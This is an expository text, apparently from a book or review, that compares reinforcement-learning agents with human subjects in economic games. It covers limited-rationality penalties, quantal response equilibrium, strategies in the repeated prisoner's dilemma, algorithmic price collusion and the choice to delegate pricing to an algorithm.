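Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the difficulty in *ADAGE*, a general framework for simulations with adaptive agents. They write that in most existing work combining machine learning with simulated economies, agents learn fixed behavioural rules and have to be retrained under new conditions. If a tax rate changes, for example, the modeller has to train the agents again. Retraining gives a new prediction, but nobody has checked whether PPO's predictions change in the same direction as people's behaviour.

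Some of the data for such a check already exist. The three cobweb markets that Hommes and colleagues ran differ only in the steepness of supply, and the students' prices swung more widely when supply was steeper. A PPO agent that finds the steady state in all three markets would show no such change in volatility. If PPO did worse as supply became steeper, that would be much more interesting than a low or high error in one market, because it would mean that the difficulty of the learning problem affects people and algorithms alike.

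For the supply-chain game, the test would need a new experiment with less capacity or a different number of retailers. The model in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that either change would alter people's orders, while retrained PPO agents would presumably keep ordering the maximum as long as stock is short.

### Later tests

In 2025 or 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of this comparison or another test of PPO against the human data from these three games. IDEAS, an online index of economics papers, lists only one work that cites Evans and Ganesh, *ADAGE*, by an overlapping team. The index is incomplete, since it omits the same group's 2025 paper on the Wasserstein distance, but neither paper reruns the original test.

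The Wasserstein paper does go back to human data, from a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, each member of a group of four decided how many of their 40 tokens to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, and a selfish player should give nothing. People gave less over time but changed their contributions slowly, usually by fewer than five tokens a round on average, and contributions peaked at round numbers such as 5 and 10. The researchers used the data to compare ways of measuring how far people move from their earlier habits, and did not train an agent on the game. The peaks make it more likely that the spikes at 15 and 25 in the Cournot data come at least partly from a preference for round numbers, because 5 and 10 have no special strategic meaning in the public goods game.

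*A Behavioral Economics Approach to Principled Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumdar et al., 2024) is the nearest independent work. It defines a family of equilibria for players who dislike risk and reason imperfectly, shows that learning agents can compute them efficiently, and reports that they capture people's patterns of play in several two-player games from experimental economics. Those are small matrix games, in which each player picks from a short list of moves, and the paper compares human play with the equilibria, not with the behaviour of a trained agent. The evidence on PPO in market games is still one study with one configuration, and a random number generator would score better than PPO on the measure that study used.

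## Learning agents with limited rationality, fitted to human choices

PPO predicted the students' choices badly, largely because it settled on one action while they spread their choices out. Evans and Ganesh address this by changing the reward and keeping the algorithm the same. Each agent starts with a prior, the choice probabilities it has before any strategic reasoning. Its reward is its payoff minus a penalty for the processing needed to move away from that prior. PPO maximises this reward, so the agent stops refining its play once further refinement would add more to the penalty than to the payoff.

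### What the processing cost does

The modified reward in each round is

payoff − λ × D(π, q), where D(π, q) = sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/q(a)).

Here π is the agent's policy, q is its prior, and λ sets how heavily thinking is penalized. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under π and its probability under q, weighted by the probabilities under π. It is zero if the policy equals the prior, and it grows as the policy concentrates on actions that are unlikely under the prior.

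This example uses a Cournot duopoly in which the rival produces 20, the prior gives each of the 25 quantities a 4% chance, and λ = 1. All money amounts are in cents per round.

| Policy | Average profit | Processing cost | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce 20 | 16.00 | 3.22 | 12.78 |
| Keep choosing at random | 13.92 | 0 | 13.92 |
| Best compromise | 15.50 | 0.54 | 14.96 |

The best policy follows from a balancing argument. Suppose the agent moves a sliver of probability from action b to action a. Its payoff rises in proportion to U(a) − U(b), where U is the expected payoff, and its divergence rises in proportion to log(π(a)/q(a)) − log(π(b)/q(b)). At the best policy the gain equals λ times the extra divergence for every pair of actions, which rearranges to

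π(a)/π(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((U(a) − U(b))/λ).

The probability of each action is proportional to prior × exp(payoff/λ). When the rival produces 20, producing 15 earns one cent less than producing 20. With equal priors, the agent is therefore exp(−1/λ) times as likely to produce 15 as 20. This ratio is 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.82 at λ = 5.

| λ | Weight of 15 or 25, relative to 20 | Weight of 8 or 32, relative to 20 | Probability of 20 |
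|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 5% |

As λ approaches zero, the agent plays its best reply, and as λ grows, its choices approach its prior. The agent often makes mistakes when they reduce its payoff only slightly, roughly as Fouraker and Siegel's students did.

The formula that Evans and Ganesh print for adding this penalty to PPO counts each action's probability twice. PPO samples one action at a time, so the penalties on the sampled actions must average to λ times the KL divergence, which a penalty of λ × log(π(a)/q(a)) achieves. The printed formula also multiplies this penalty by π(a), which reduces it from 1.61λ to 0.32λ for a quantity that the agent chooses 20% of the time.

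Under the true KL divergence, an action that the agent chooses less often than under its prior earns a bonus. This bonus grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so every action keeps some probability. Under the printed formula with 25 equally likely quantities, the bonus never exceeds about 0.015λ, so training can reduce a poor quantity's probability to zero. If the code uses the printed formula, the agents follow the exponential rule only loosely, and a fitted λ of 5 doesn't have the meaning given in the table.

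### Quantal response equilibrium

So far the rival's choice has been fixed at 20. When both firms choose noisily, each has to respond to the other's noise. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposed the standard solution. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given the probabilities with which the others actually choose theirs. In the usual exponential version, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

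In the Cournot duopoly, the QRE is a bell curve centred on the Nash quantity of 20 and cut off at 8 and 32, with λ setting its width. A firm's expected profit from each quantity depends only on its rival's average output. If the rival's choices are symmetric around 20, they average 20, and the exponential rule produces choices that are also symmetric around 20.

In the usual derivation of QRE, each player adds a random error to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. A particular bell-like error distribution gives the exponential formula. (That literature often writes λ for the inverse of the λ here, so a large value there means precise play.) Evans and Ganesh derive the same formula from a cost of thinking, so we can't use it to determine why a student missed the best choice. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response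 Equilibrium*, point out that the error term could stand for miscalculation or for motives that the payoff function leaves out. A student who gave up a cent just to hold down a rival's profit would look the same as one who reasoned badly.

The Evans and Ganesh method approximates a QRE when all agents have the same λ and a uniform prior, and training finds the best policy for the modified reward. Even then, the agents learn about each other only through simulated play, whereas each player in a QRE correctly anticipates the others' probabilities. PPO is also not generally guaranteed to converge to a QRE. When λ differs across agents, the nearest concept is what Evans and Ganesh call a subjective heterogeneous QRE, in which players may be wrong about how well the others reason.

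### Training with the limits in place

Evans and Ganesh reject the easier approach of training rational agents first and adding mistakes to the finished policy, because the best reply to a perfect player isn't the best reply to one who makes mistakes. They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, and the Cournot triopoly provides a numerical example.

Rational training leads each of three firms to produce 15 units. If errors are added after training, using the exponential rule with λ = 5 and payoffs calculated against two rivals at 15, the most likely quantity is still 15. The average rises to about 17.1, because output can fall only 7 units below 15 but can rise 17 above it. Against two rivals who average 17.1, the most profitable quantity is about 13, so the agents' errors are centered on the wrong quantity.

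If the errors are there from the start, each firm adapts to the others' overproduction. The triopoly then settles with an average of 16.4 and a best reply of 13.6, so 14 is the most likely choice. (In the duopoly it makes no difference, because the range from 8 to 32 is symmetric around 20 and the errors cancel.)

Evans and Ganesh train one shared network for agents with different skills, giving it each agent's identity, λ and prior as inputs. They draw each agent's λ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set negative draws to zero. Training on many values of λ teaches the network to interpolate between them, so the same weights can represent both experts and beginners. Training a separate policy for each agent would take a lot of computation with many agents, and every new value of λ would need new training.

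That leaves two parameters to fit, μ and σ. Evans and Ganesh try seven values of μ from 0 to 10 and six ratios of σ to μ from 0 to 1, which gives 37 distinct combinations because the ratio is irrelevant when μ is zero. For each split of the human data, they keep the pair with the lowest error on the fitting half.

Varying λ across agents lets the model match how often the students chose 20 without ruling out choices far from it. With a single λ, the duopoly's bell curve puts 20% of choices on 20, as the students did, only if λ is about 0.3. At that value the agent produces 15 less than 1% of the time, although 15 was one of the students' peaks. When λ varies and σ equals μ, about 16% of the draws are negative and are set to zero. Those agents play the exact best reply while the others' choices scatter, which gives a sharp spike at 20 on top of a broad base.

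Runco (2016), in *What Model Best Describes Initial Choices in a Cournot Duopoly Experiment?*, found a similar mixture with a different method. He compared QRE with three other models on students' first choices in a Cournot duopoly. A level-k model, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason, fit best, with 68.5% of players at level 0, 13.2% at level 1 and 18.3% at level 8. Each step halves the distance to equilibrium in a linear duopoly, so level-8 players choose almost exactly the Nash quantity. A single average level of skill would describe neither them nor the level-0 players, who don't reason strategically.

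### The fitted scores

The fitted agent had the lowest error of the three models in every game. The last column gives the earlier estimates for a player who chooses at random.

| Game | PPO | Fitted agent | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.02 | About 0.14, if one order in ten was above 90 |
| Cournot, two firms | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Cournot, three firms | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03–0.04 |
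| Cobweb | 0.03 | 0.01 | Not calculated |

Overfitting is not a major concern, because two parameters are too few to memorise hundreds of decisions and the scores come from data not used in the fitting. However, the equilibrium is a weak benchmark. It has no free parameters and puts all its probability on one action, which this measure penalises heavily. The grid runs from the equilibrium to λ = 10, which gives every duopoly quantity a probability between 2.7% and 4.9%, close to random choice. A search over this range was almost certain to beat the equilibrium, and in both Cournot games the fitted agent scores no better than a random chooser to two decimal places.

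Evans and Ganesh note that the best fit never had μ = 0 or σ = 0, and conclude that both limited reasoning and differences in skill are useful. The measure made the first conclusion inevitable. The second is more informative, but the Cournot data pool two information conditions, so the mixture of λ values may reflect differences between those conditions rather than differences in skill.

The supply-chain result is the best evidence for the method, because there the fitted agent does far better than both PPO and random choice. It is also puzzling, because with equal priors the exponential rule makes the most profitable order the most likely one. Against rivals who mostly order between 60 and 80, the most profitable order is in the high 80s or above, so a peak between 60 and 80 would give agents a reason to order more, and the peak would move up. Even when all rivals choose at random, the best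 order is about 97. An equilibrium of this rule should therefore peak close to 100 at every λ, though only slightly when λ is large. The published fit must depend partly on something in the training that the rule doesn't describe, such as agents that stopped learning before they reached the equilibrium.

λ is measured in the same units as the game's payoffs, which are around 16 in the duopoly, up to 250 in the supply chain and up to 1,300 in the cobweb market. In the supply chain, against a rival ordering 70, an order of 60 earns 41 less than an order of 90, so at λ = 10, the top of the grid, it has only 0.017 times the weight. A cobweb forecast that misses by 0.5 loses 65 points and has 0.0015 times the weight of a perfect one. If the agents had trained on these raw payoffs, even the top of the grid would have produced near-perfect play in both games, and neither fit would have been possible.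 Evans and Ganesh don't mention rescaling the payoffs. Either they rescaled them without reporting it, or the agents' scatter came from something other than the choice rule. Anyone reusing the fitted values would need to know which.

In the cobweb market, the fitted agent reproduces both the average price and its wide swings, and Evans and Ganesh attribute the excess volatility to limited rationality. That is sensible for a market that amplifies small errors so strongly, but independent errors can't explain all of the volatility. Each producer supplies between 0 and 2 units, so six producers who err independently can't push the variance of the price above about 2.9. The most volatile student market had a variance of 4.23. People's forecasts in that market almost certainly moved together, perhaps because all six were reacting to the same past prices. A model of noisy individuals also has to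 get that common reaction right, and a histogram of prices doesn't show whether it does.

### Round numbers and the freedom of the prior

The fitted curve is smooth, so it misses the Cournot peaks at 15, 20 and 25. Evans and Ganesh then gave the agents a new prior with extra weight on 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The peaks appeared in the right places and the fit improved a lot. Evans and Ganesh rightly left this version out of their score table because they had designed it after seeing the data.

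With λ = 5 and equal priors, a duopolist is 1.09 times as likely to choose 15 as 14. If the prior gives 15 three times the weight of 14, the factor rises to 3.3, almost entirely because of the prior rather than the payoffs.

For any λ above zero, some prior exactly reproduces any set of choice probabilities that are all above zero. That prior is proportional to each action's observed share divided by exp(payoff/λ). Haile and colleagues proved a very similar result for QRE. If the researcher may choose the distribution of errors, QRE can fit any behavior in any such game, even when the errors must be independent across actions or must all have the same distribution. A good fit to one game is then no evidence for the model. The usual exponential version with one λ is much stricter. In a game with three actions, for example, the possible choice probabilities form a triangle, and this version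 can typically fit only those on a curve within it. The uniform-prior agent is closer to this strict version, while the round-number agent is closer to the version with freely chosen errors.

Haile and colleagues recommend testing across related games, with assumptions about how the errors may change from one to the next. The triopoly already provides one such test of the round-number prior. There, 10 and 20 are equally round and equally far from the Nash quantity of 15, so the prior should produce peaks of about the same height at both. If the rivals produce more than 15 on average, as they did in many of the markets, 10 is more profitable than 20 and its peak should be taller. Evans and Ganesh single out a peak at 20 and mention none at 10. Round numbers may explain why students chose 20 over 19 or 21, but something else, probably rivalry, has to explain why they chose 20 over 10.

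The same gap affects μ and σ, which Evans and Ganesh fit separately for each game and never carry over from one game to another. The two Cournot games would be the natural place to try carrying them over, since they share a price formula and a range of quantities. If μ and σ describe how well students reason, values fitted to the two-firm game should predict play in the three-firm game. If they have to change with the number of firms, they do little more than describe the data. A second easy test would be to fit early and late rounds separately. Chen and colleagues found that retailers became more rational with repetition, so the fitted λ should fall over the 30 rounds. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* also found that Cournot players adjust to past play, which a fixed λ ignores.

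Chen and colleagues had already fitted a QRE to the supply-chain data by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed orders most probable, without simulating learning. Evans and Ganesh don't compare their agent with that model or with a level-k model, so it's unclear what the learning algorithm adds. In games this small, calculating the equilibrium directly is quicker and more exact. A good argument for the learned version is that it should still run with a hundred different agents, when the equilibrium is too hard to compute, but the laboratory games can't test this.

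### Charging for attention

Evans and Ganesh built on the method in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022). That method uses rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much information to take in because attention takes effort. The penalty is λ times the mutual information between the agent's observations and actions, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's policy in each situation and its average policy across all situations. This average policy serves as the prior and changes during training, whereas Evans and Ganesh fix their prior in advance.

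An agent that does the same thing in every situation incurs no penalty under this rule, however precise its action is. The equilibrium in each market game is a constant (produce 20, order 100, forecast 5.91), so a rationally inattentive agent could play all three perfectly without attending to anything. The theory covers people who react too little to news, but it includes no penalty for working out the equilibrium, which seems to be where the students struggled.

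Mu and colleagues tested their method on a manager who sets wages. In the simplest version, the manager sees a worker's output and writes a pay schedule. In 1976 the economist James Mirrlees worked out the best shape for such a schedule in a model where the manager also pays for a more accurate view of output. The learned schedules closely matched that general shape. When a more accurate view cost more, the manager earned less and chose flatter schedules, in which pay depended less on output.

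They also replaced the attention cost with an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a fixed uniform prior. A manager can pay nothing whatever the output, which takes no attention, so costly attention should never push profit below what that schedule earns. Profit fell to this floor and stopped under the attention cost, but it fell below the floor under the entropy penalty, because a uniform prior favours erratic pay. This is a reason to be cautious about uniform priors in general, since a tired or busy person usually falls back on a routine rather than on random choice.

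In a longer version, the manager supervised four workers whose ability was hidden. When each worker's output became harder to observe, wages became more equal and higher on average. When effort became harder to observe, the workers put in more of it to appear able, and wages hardly changed. Mu and colleagues had no human data for these settings, so the results don't establish whether real managers are inattentive in this way.

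Attention costs are also harder to compute, because the average policy depends on how often each situation comes up, which nobody knows in advance. Mu and colleagues estimate the cost by training a second network to distinguish real observation-action pairs from shuffled ones. Evans and Ganesh's method doesn't need this step because the prior is given.

### Charging by distance

Evans and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein distance because the KL divergence does not account for how near actions are to each other. They also note that the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that uses an action with zero probability under the prior. A natural prior for a student in a repeated game is to repeat the last round's action. This prior gives every other action zero probability, so a KL penalty would rule out any change, whereas the Wasserstein distance stays finite.

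The public goods data that motivate the proposal fit it well, since people mostly shifted their contributions by a few tokens at a time. Nobody has yet trained an agent with the penalty, but the Cournot duopoly suggests what would happen. Suppose that a firm produced 25 last round, its rival produces 20, and each unit of change costs 0.25 cents. Moving from 25 to 24 gains 0.36 cents and moving on to 23 gains another 0.28, so the firm makes both cuts. Moving to 22 would gain only 0.20, which is less than the cost, so the firm stops at 23, staying near its previous output as people do.

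However, the Wasserstein agent stops at exactly 23 every time, because its penalty moves each starting point to one particular place, whereas the KL penalty makes the best policy random. With a uniform prior, every starting quantity above 23 moves down to 23, every one below 17 moves up to 17, and the rest stay put. This puts 40% of choices at 17 and another 40% at 23, and almost nothing in the students' data looks like that. Evans and colleagues also allow the penalty to rise with the square of the distance. Each starting quantity then moves part of the way towards 20 and the pile-ups disappear, but any remaining scatter still comes from the prior. A Wasserstein agent would therefore need a good model of habits before it could explain much about choices. It seems better suited to explaining how a player's choices change from one round to the next than to explaining a pooled histogram.

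### Learning agents as the benchmark

Macías (2025), in *The Agentic Perspective in Experimental Economics*, proposes a different division of labour. The essay argues that the main job of experimental economics is to build artificial copies of its subjects, in four steps:

1. Find optimal play, by algebra where possible and by reinforcement learning where the game is too complex.
2. Run the experiment with people.
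3. Fit a model of how people deviate from the optimum, allowing for differences between them.
4. Let the fitted agents play the game and compare the results with the human ones.

Reinforcement learning is used only for the first step here, which suits it because PPO came much closer to the equilibrium than to the students' play. Evans and Ganesh combine the first and third steps, since the same training run both searches for good play and limits it. Keeping the two steps separate makes it easier to find the source of a bad prediction.

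Macías also gives an example of a model tested on experiments it was not fitted to, a test that the fitted market agents lack. Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) modelled public goods games with players who differ in selfishness, altruism and concern for fairness. They fitted the model to one experiment from 1988, then used it to predict several experiments by other researchers. It reproduced most of the results.

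The claim that any gap between theory and a well-run experiment must come from human shortcomings holds only if the benchmark is right. Fouraker and Siegel's pairs played 25 rounds together, and in a repeated game two people who share the market at 15 each may be playing very well. A learned benchmark adds a further risk because PPO's result depends on its settings. A researcher who treated its partly collusive prices in the airline market as optimal play would have classified people who competed at the Nash price as making mistakes.

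## How people and algorithms sustain cooperation in repeated games

A histogram of quantities can't show what each firm would do if the other cheated, so economists usually study strategy in a smaller game. Suppose the firms in Fouraker and Siegel's duopoly could produce only 15 or 20. A firm's profit per round, in cents, would be:

| | Rival produces 15 | Rival produces 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce 15 | 18 | 15 |
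| Produce 20 | 20 | 16 |

A firm earns more by producing 20 than 15 whatever its rival does, but both firms earn more if they both produce 15 than if they both produce 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which producing 15 means cooperating and producing 20 means defecting. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Over many rounds, a firm can base its output on its rival's earlier choices.

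A player who remembers one round needs a rule for four situations. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the rival defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

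Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then never cooperates again. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. All three strategies behave identically while both players cooperate, and differ only after a defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting forever. Two grim trigger players never return to cooperation. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating.

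### People and Q-learners in the same twelve games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with tabular Q-learning algorithms in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. After every round, the match continued with probability 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which gives average lengths of 2, 4, 10 and 20 rounds. The algorithms used this probability as their discount factor.

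Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is high enough for grim trigger to deter cheating. The minimum chance is 0.72 with a reward of 32, 0.40 with 40 and 0.08 with 48, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in every version except the one with the lowest reward and shortest matches. In the two-quantity Cournot game above, the minimum is 0.5.

The human data for eight versions of the game came from earlier laboratory studies. Kasberger and colleagues ran the other four with 240 participants, who changed partners after each match and played up to about 15 matches. Each algorithm stored a table of eight values, one for each of two actions in four situations. Each pair of algorithms trained together until neither had changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. Learning then stopped, and the researchers measured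 cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds. They tested 1,000 pairs per version.

The baseline settings came from Calvano and co-authors' pricing experiment. With these settings, random exploration alone visits each entry in the Q-table about 20 times, compared with about 1,000 times in a high-exploration variant. The results table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Chance of another round | Reward | People | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, high exploration |
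|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

With the baseline settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. The other four gaps still ranged from 14 to 41 percentage points. In the version with a reward of 40 and a 0.9 chance of another round, the algorithms' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 45 points, so most pairs cooperated almost always or almost never. The roughly 39% that almost always cooperated ranked above every human group, and a rank test with only six human groups has little power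 to detect a difference in that case. The comparison also favours the algorithms in one respect, because the human figures include people's first attempts, while the algorithms' figures exclude all of their training.

With twelve versions, we can test whether the algorithms respond to a rule change as people do, which the market-game comparisons did not allow. Ranking the versions by human cooperation and by baseline algorithmic cooperation gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the size of the response can differ greatly. When the reward rises from 32 to 40 in matches that average four rounds, human cooperation rises from 19% to 60%, while algorithmic cooperation rises from zero to 0.4%.

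With more exploration, the algorithms cooperate more than people instead of less in the two versions with the longest matches and a reward of 40 or 48, by 2 and 4 points. If they also remember two rounds instead of one, the gaps grow to 14 and 12 points. Where cooperation is harder to sustain, more exploration mostly makes the algorithms cooperate less. A likely reason is that defecting against a rival who chooses at random earns 37.5 on average, while cooperating earns between 22 and 30, depending on the reward. A long random phase therefore teaches both algorithms to defect, and cooperation has to develop again afterwards.

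### How to tell which strategy somebody is playing

Researchers can read a Q-learner's strategy from its table, but they have to infer a person's strategy from choices. Kasberger and colleagues use the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The method starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes each person follows one of them, making the prescribed choice with probability σ and the opposite choice otherwise. If σ is 0.95 and a person's choices match tit-for-tat in 19 of 20 rounds, the probability of those choices under tit-for-tat is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.02. Under a candidate that matches only 15 rounds, it is about one in seven million. The method finds the share of people following each strategy, and the value of σ, that together make everyone's choices most probable.

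The estimation method can only find strategies on its list of candidates. It also needs data in which players make mistakes, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger look identical until someone defects. People make mistakes on their own, but trained Q-learners don't, so the researchers forced one algorithm in each pair to deviate in three rounds and observed how the other responded. The estimates closely matched the strategies they had read from the Q-tables.

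In the four versions with the longest matches and highest rewards, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants account for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The variants include more lenient rules, such as defecting only after the rival has defected twice. The split between the two families is less certain. With a reward of 48, the tit-for-tat family's share falls from 69% to 44% and the grim trigger family's rises from 17% to 49% when the chance of another round goes from 0.9 to 0.95, yet cooperation barely changes. With so few defections, the data probably can't separate the families well, so the evidence that people retaliate is much stronger than the evidence on how long they keep punishing.

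Algorithms with the baseline settings almost never learned grim trigger. In the version with the highest reward and longest matches, 64% of them learned win-shift-lose-shift, 10% win-stay-lose-shift and 6% tit-for-tat. People played neither win-shift-lose-shift nor win-stay-lose-shift. When two win-shift-lose-shift players meet, they alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, so they cooperate half the time. The algorithms' 60% cooperation rate in that version therefore comes mostly from pairs that alternate, while people's 88% comes from pairs that mostly cooperate steadily.

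Win-shift-lose-shift is not an equilibrium strategy. With a reward of 48, a player who defects in a round when both players are due to cooperate earns 50 instead of 48 and loses nothing later, since both would defect in the next round anyway. Kasberger and colleagues explain how the strategy can arise. Suppose both learners have come to defect in every situation. Each earns 25 a round, so the stored value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 25/(1 − 0.95) = 500 in the longest matches. The stored value of cooperating in that situation rarely changes, because the learner rarely tries it. Once the value of defecting drops below the value of cooperating, the learner switches to cooperating. If the other learner switches at about the same time, both earn 48 and keep cooperating after mutual defection. More exploration makes win-shift-lose-shift less common, and win-stay-lose-shift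 becomes the most common strategy in the versions that favour cooperation.

People in the laboratory change partners, whereas each algorithm had trained with only one, which could explain part of the difference between them. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained algorithms in groups of ten, with random new partners after each match. Cooperation fell below 10% except in the two versions where high-exploration algorithms had cooperated more than people. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. Training with changing partners thus made the algorithms' strategies a little more like people's, though they still rarely learned tit-for-tat, but it made their cooperation rates less like people's. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may explain some of the change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing algorithms also depended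 on familiar partners, and lost most of their high prices when they met new rivals.

A model can predict people's choices well without identifying the strategy they use. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, trained several kinds of learning algorithm to copy human choices in the repeated dilemma. Algorithms that ignored previous rounds fitted best, and Lin and colleagues suggest that people may ignore them too. This is hard to reconcile with estimates that people use tit-for-tat and grim trigger. But when two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, or defect throughout, an algorithm can easily predict their choices without using the previous round.

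### A market in which the algorithms colluded more

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learners into the same price-setting market and found the opposite ranking for two firms. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4. Firms have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Firms tied for the lowest price split the customers. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and joint profit is highest at 4. People played three matches of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with a 0.95 chance of another round and different opponents in each match. The table gives average market prices.

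| Market | People, match 1 | People, match 2 | People, match 3 | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three firms | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Pairs of algorithms charged almost exactly the collusive price, while pairs of people charged much less. Trios of algorithms beat inexperienced people, but people had caught up by the third match.

These results are compatible with those from the prisoner's dilemma, because Werner's duopoly resembles the versions in which the algorithms did best. A firm that undercuts a collusive rival earns 180 in that round instead of 120, then 30 a round if both firms go back to a price of 1 for good. Undercutting is then no more profitable than colluding if the chance of another round is at least (180 − 120)/(180 − 30) = 0.4, the same minimum as in the dilemma with a reward of 40. In that dilemma, with a 0.95 chance of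 another round, the cooperation rate was 55% for baseline Q-learners, 85% for high-exploration ones and 83% for people.

Werner's algorithms explored far more than the baseline Q-learners did. The settings Werner selected for two firms imply about 100 million random choices by each firm, for a table of 216 entries. Werner ran ten million simulations for each market size and picked the algorithm that best combined high profits with good replies to its rival, as a firm choosing a pricing tool might. Kasberger and colleagues took their settings from earlier work and did not tune them for performance. Tuning doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Werner reports similar comparisons with people at other settings.

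The number of actions probably matters more for the people. In a two-action dilemma there is only one way to cooperate. With six prices, a player can charge 3 as a cautious attempt at cooperation, and a rival who charges 4 that round will see it as cheating. The measures also differ. The market price is the lowest price any firm sets, so one undercutter determines it, whereas a cooperation rate also counts the other player's cooperative choice. Werner's participants had three matches to learn, but in a follow-up with six matches, the algorithms still led in duopolies.

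The two studies agree better on strategy. Werner's selected algorithm charges 4 if every firm charged 4 or every firm charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. This is a price version of win-stay-lose-shift, and all of the 100 best-performing duopoly algorithms learned it. In 81% of the duopoly runs with the selected settings, deviating from the learned strategy was unprofitable, so these algorithms had learned to punish deviations effectively, unlike those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined.

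### One person, one algorithm

Werner then let people play against the trained algorithm, which no longer learned. Prices over the three matches averaged 2.61 in markets with one person and one algorithm, not significantly different from the 2.48 in markets with two people. In three-firm markets, prices averaged 1.86 with three people, 1.32 with two people and one algorithm, and 2.48 with one person and two algorithms.

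In markets with three firms, a single algorithm playing with two people lowered prices because its rule is strict. It returns to a price of 4 only after all three firms have charged the same price, either 4 or 1, so both people have to charge that price in the same round. Most failed to coordinate on a price above 1. In an earlier experiment that Werner discusses, a tit-for-tat algorithm in the same position raised prices.

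People who understood the rule could also exploit it. They charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, took the whole market, then charged 1 to reset the algorithm, and repeated the cycle. Against one algorithm, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, compared with 120 from steady collusion. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, compared with 80 from steady collusion. Werner estimates that 29% of people used this strategy in each case, although it earned more than collusion only against two algorithms. Steady collusion was the most common choice in both cases, at 61% against one algorithm and 48% against two.

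Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove a related limit on prices in markets where the cheapest seller wins everything. They assume that algorithms play an equilibrium of the repeated game and that one seller with no more than the median profit switches to pricing by hand, doing about as well over time as the best fixed price would. With N sellers, the average price can then be at most about (ln N + 1)/N on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1. This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers but 0.85 with two, so a duopoly can still keep most of the collusive price. The limit does not hold if the algorithms can detect who has switched and adapt, and prices can then stay high with any number of sellers.

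### When people choose whether to delegate

In practice, firms choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this choice with 300 participants, using Werner's duopoly and the same trained algorithm. A baseline group of 100 set prices themselves. Another 100 could hand over all pricing for a whole match (outsourcing), and the last 100 could take the algorithm's price as a recommendation and override it in any round. After practice rounds against the algorithm, everyone played five matches with changing partners.

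The two groups with access to the algorithm also saw a table of profits from Werner's experiment. A firm earned 2,120 if both firms used the algorithm and 1,313 if neither did. If only one did, that firm earned 1,190 and its rival earned 1,577. By those figures, adopting the algorithm raises expected profit for anyone who thinks there is at least a 19% chance that the rival will adopt it too.

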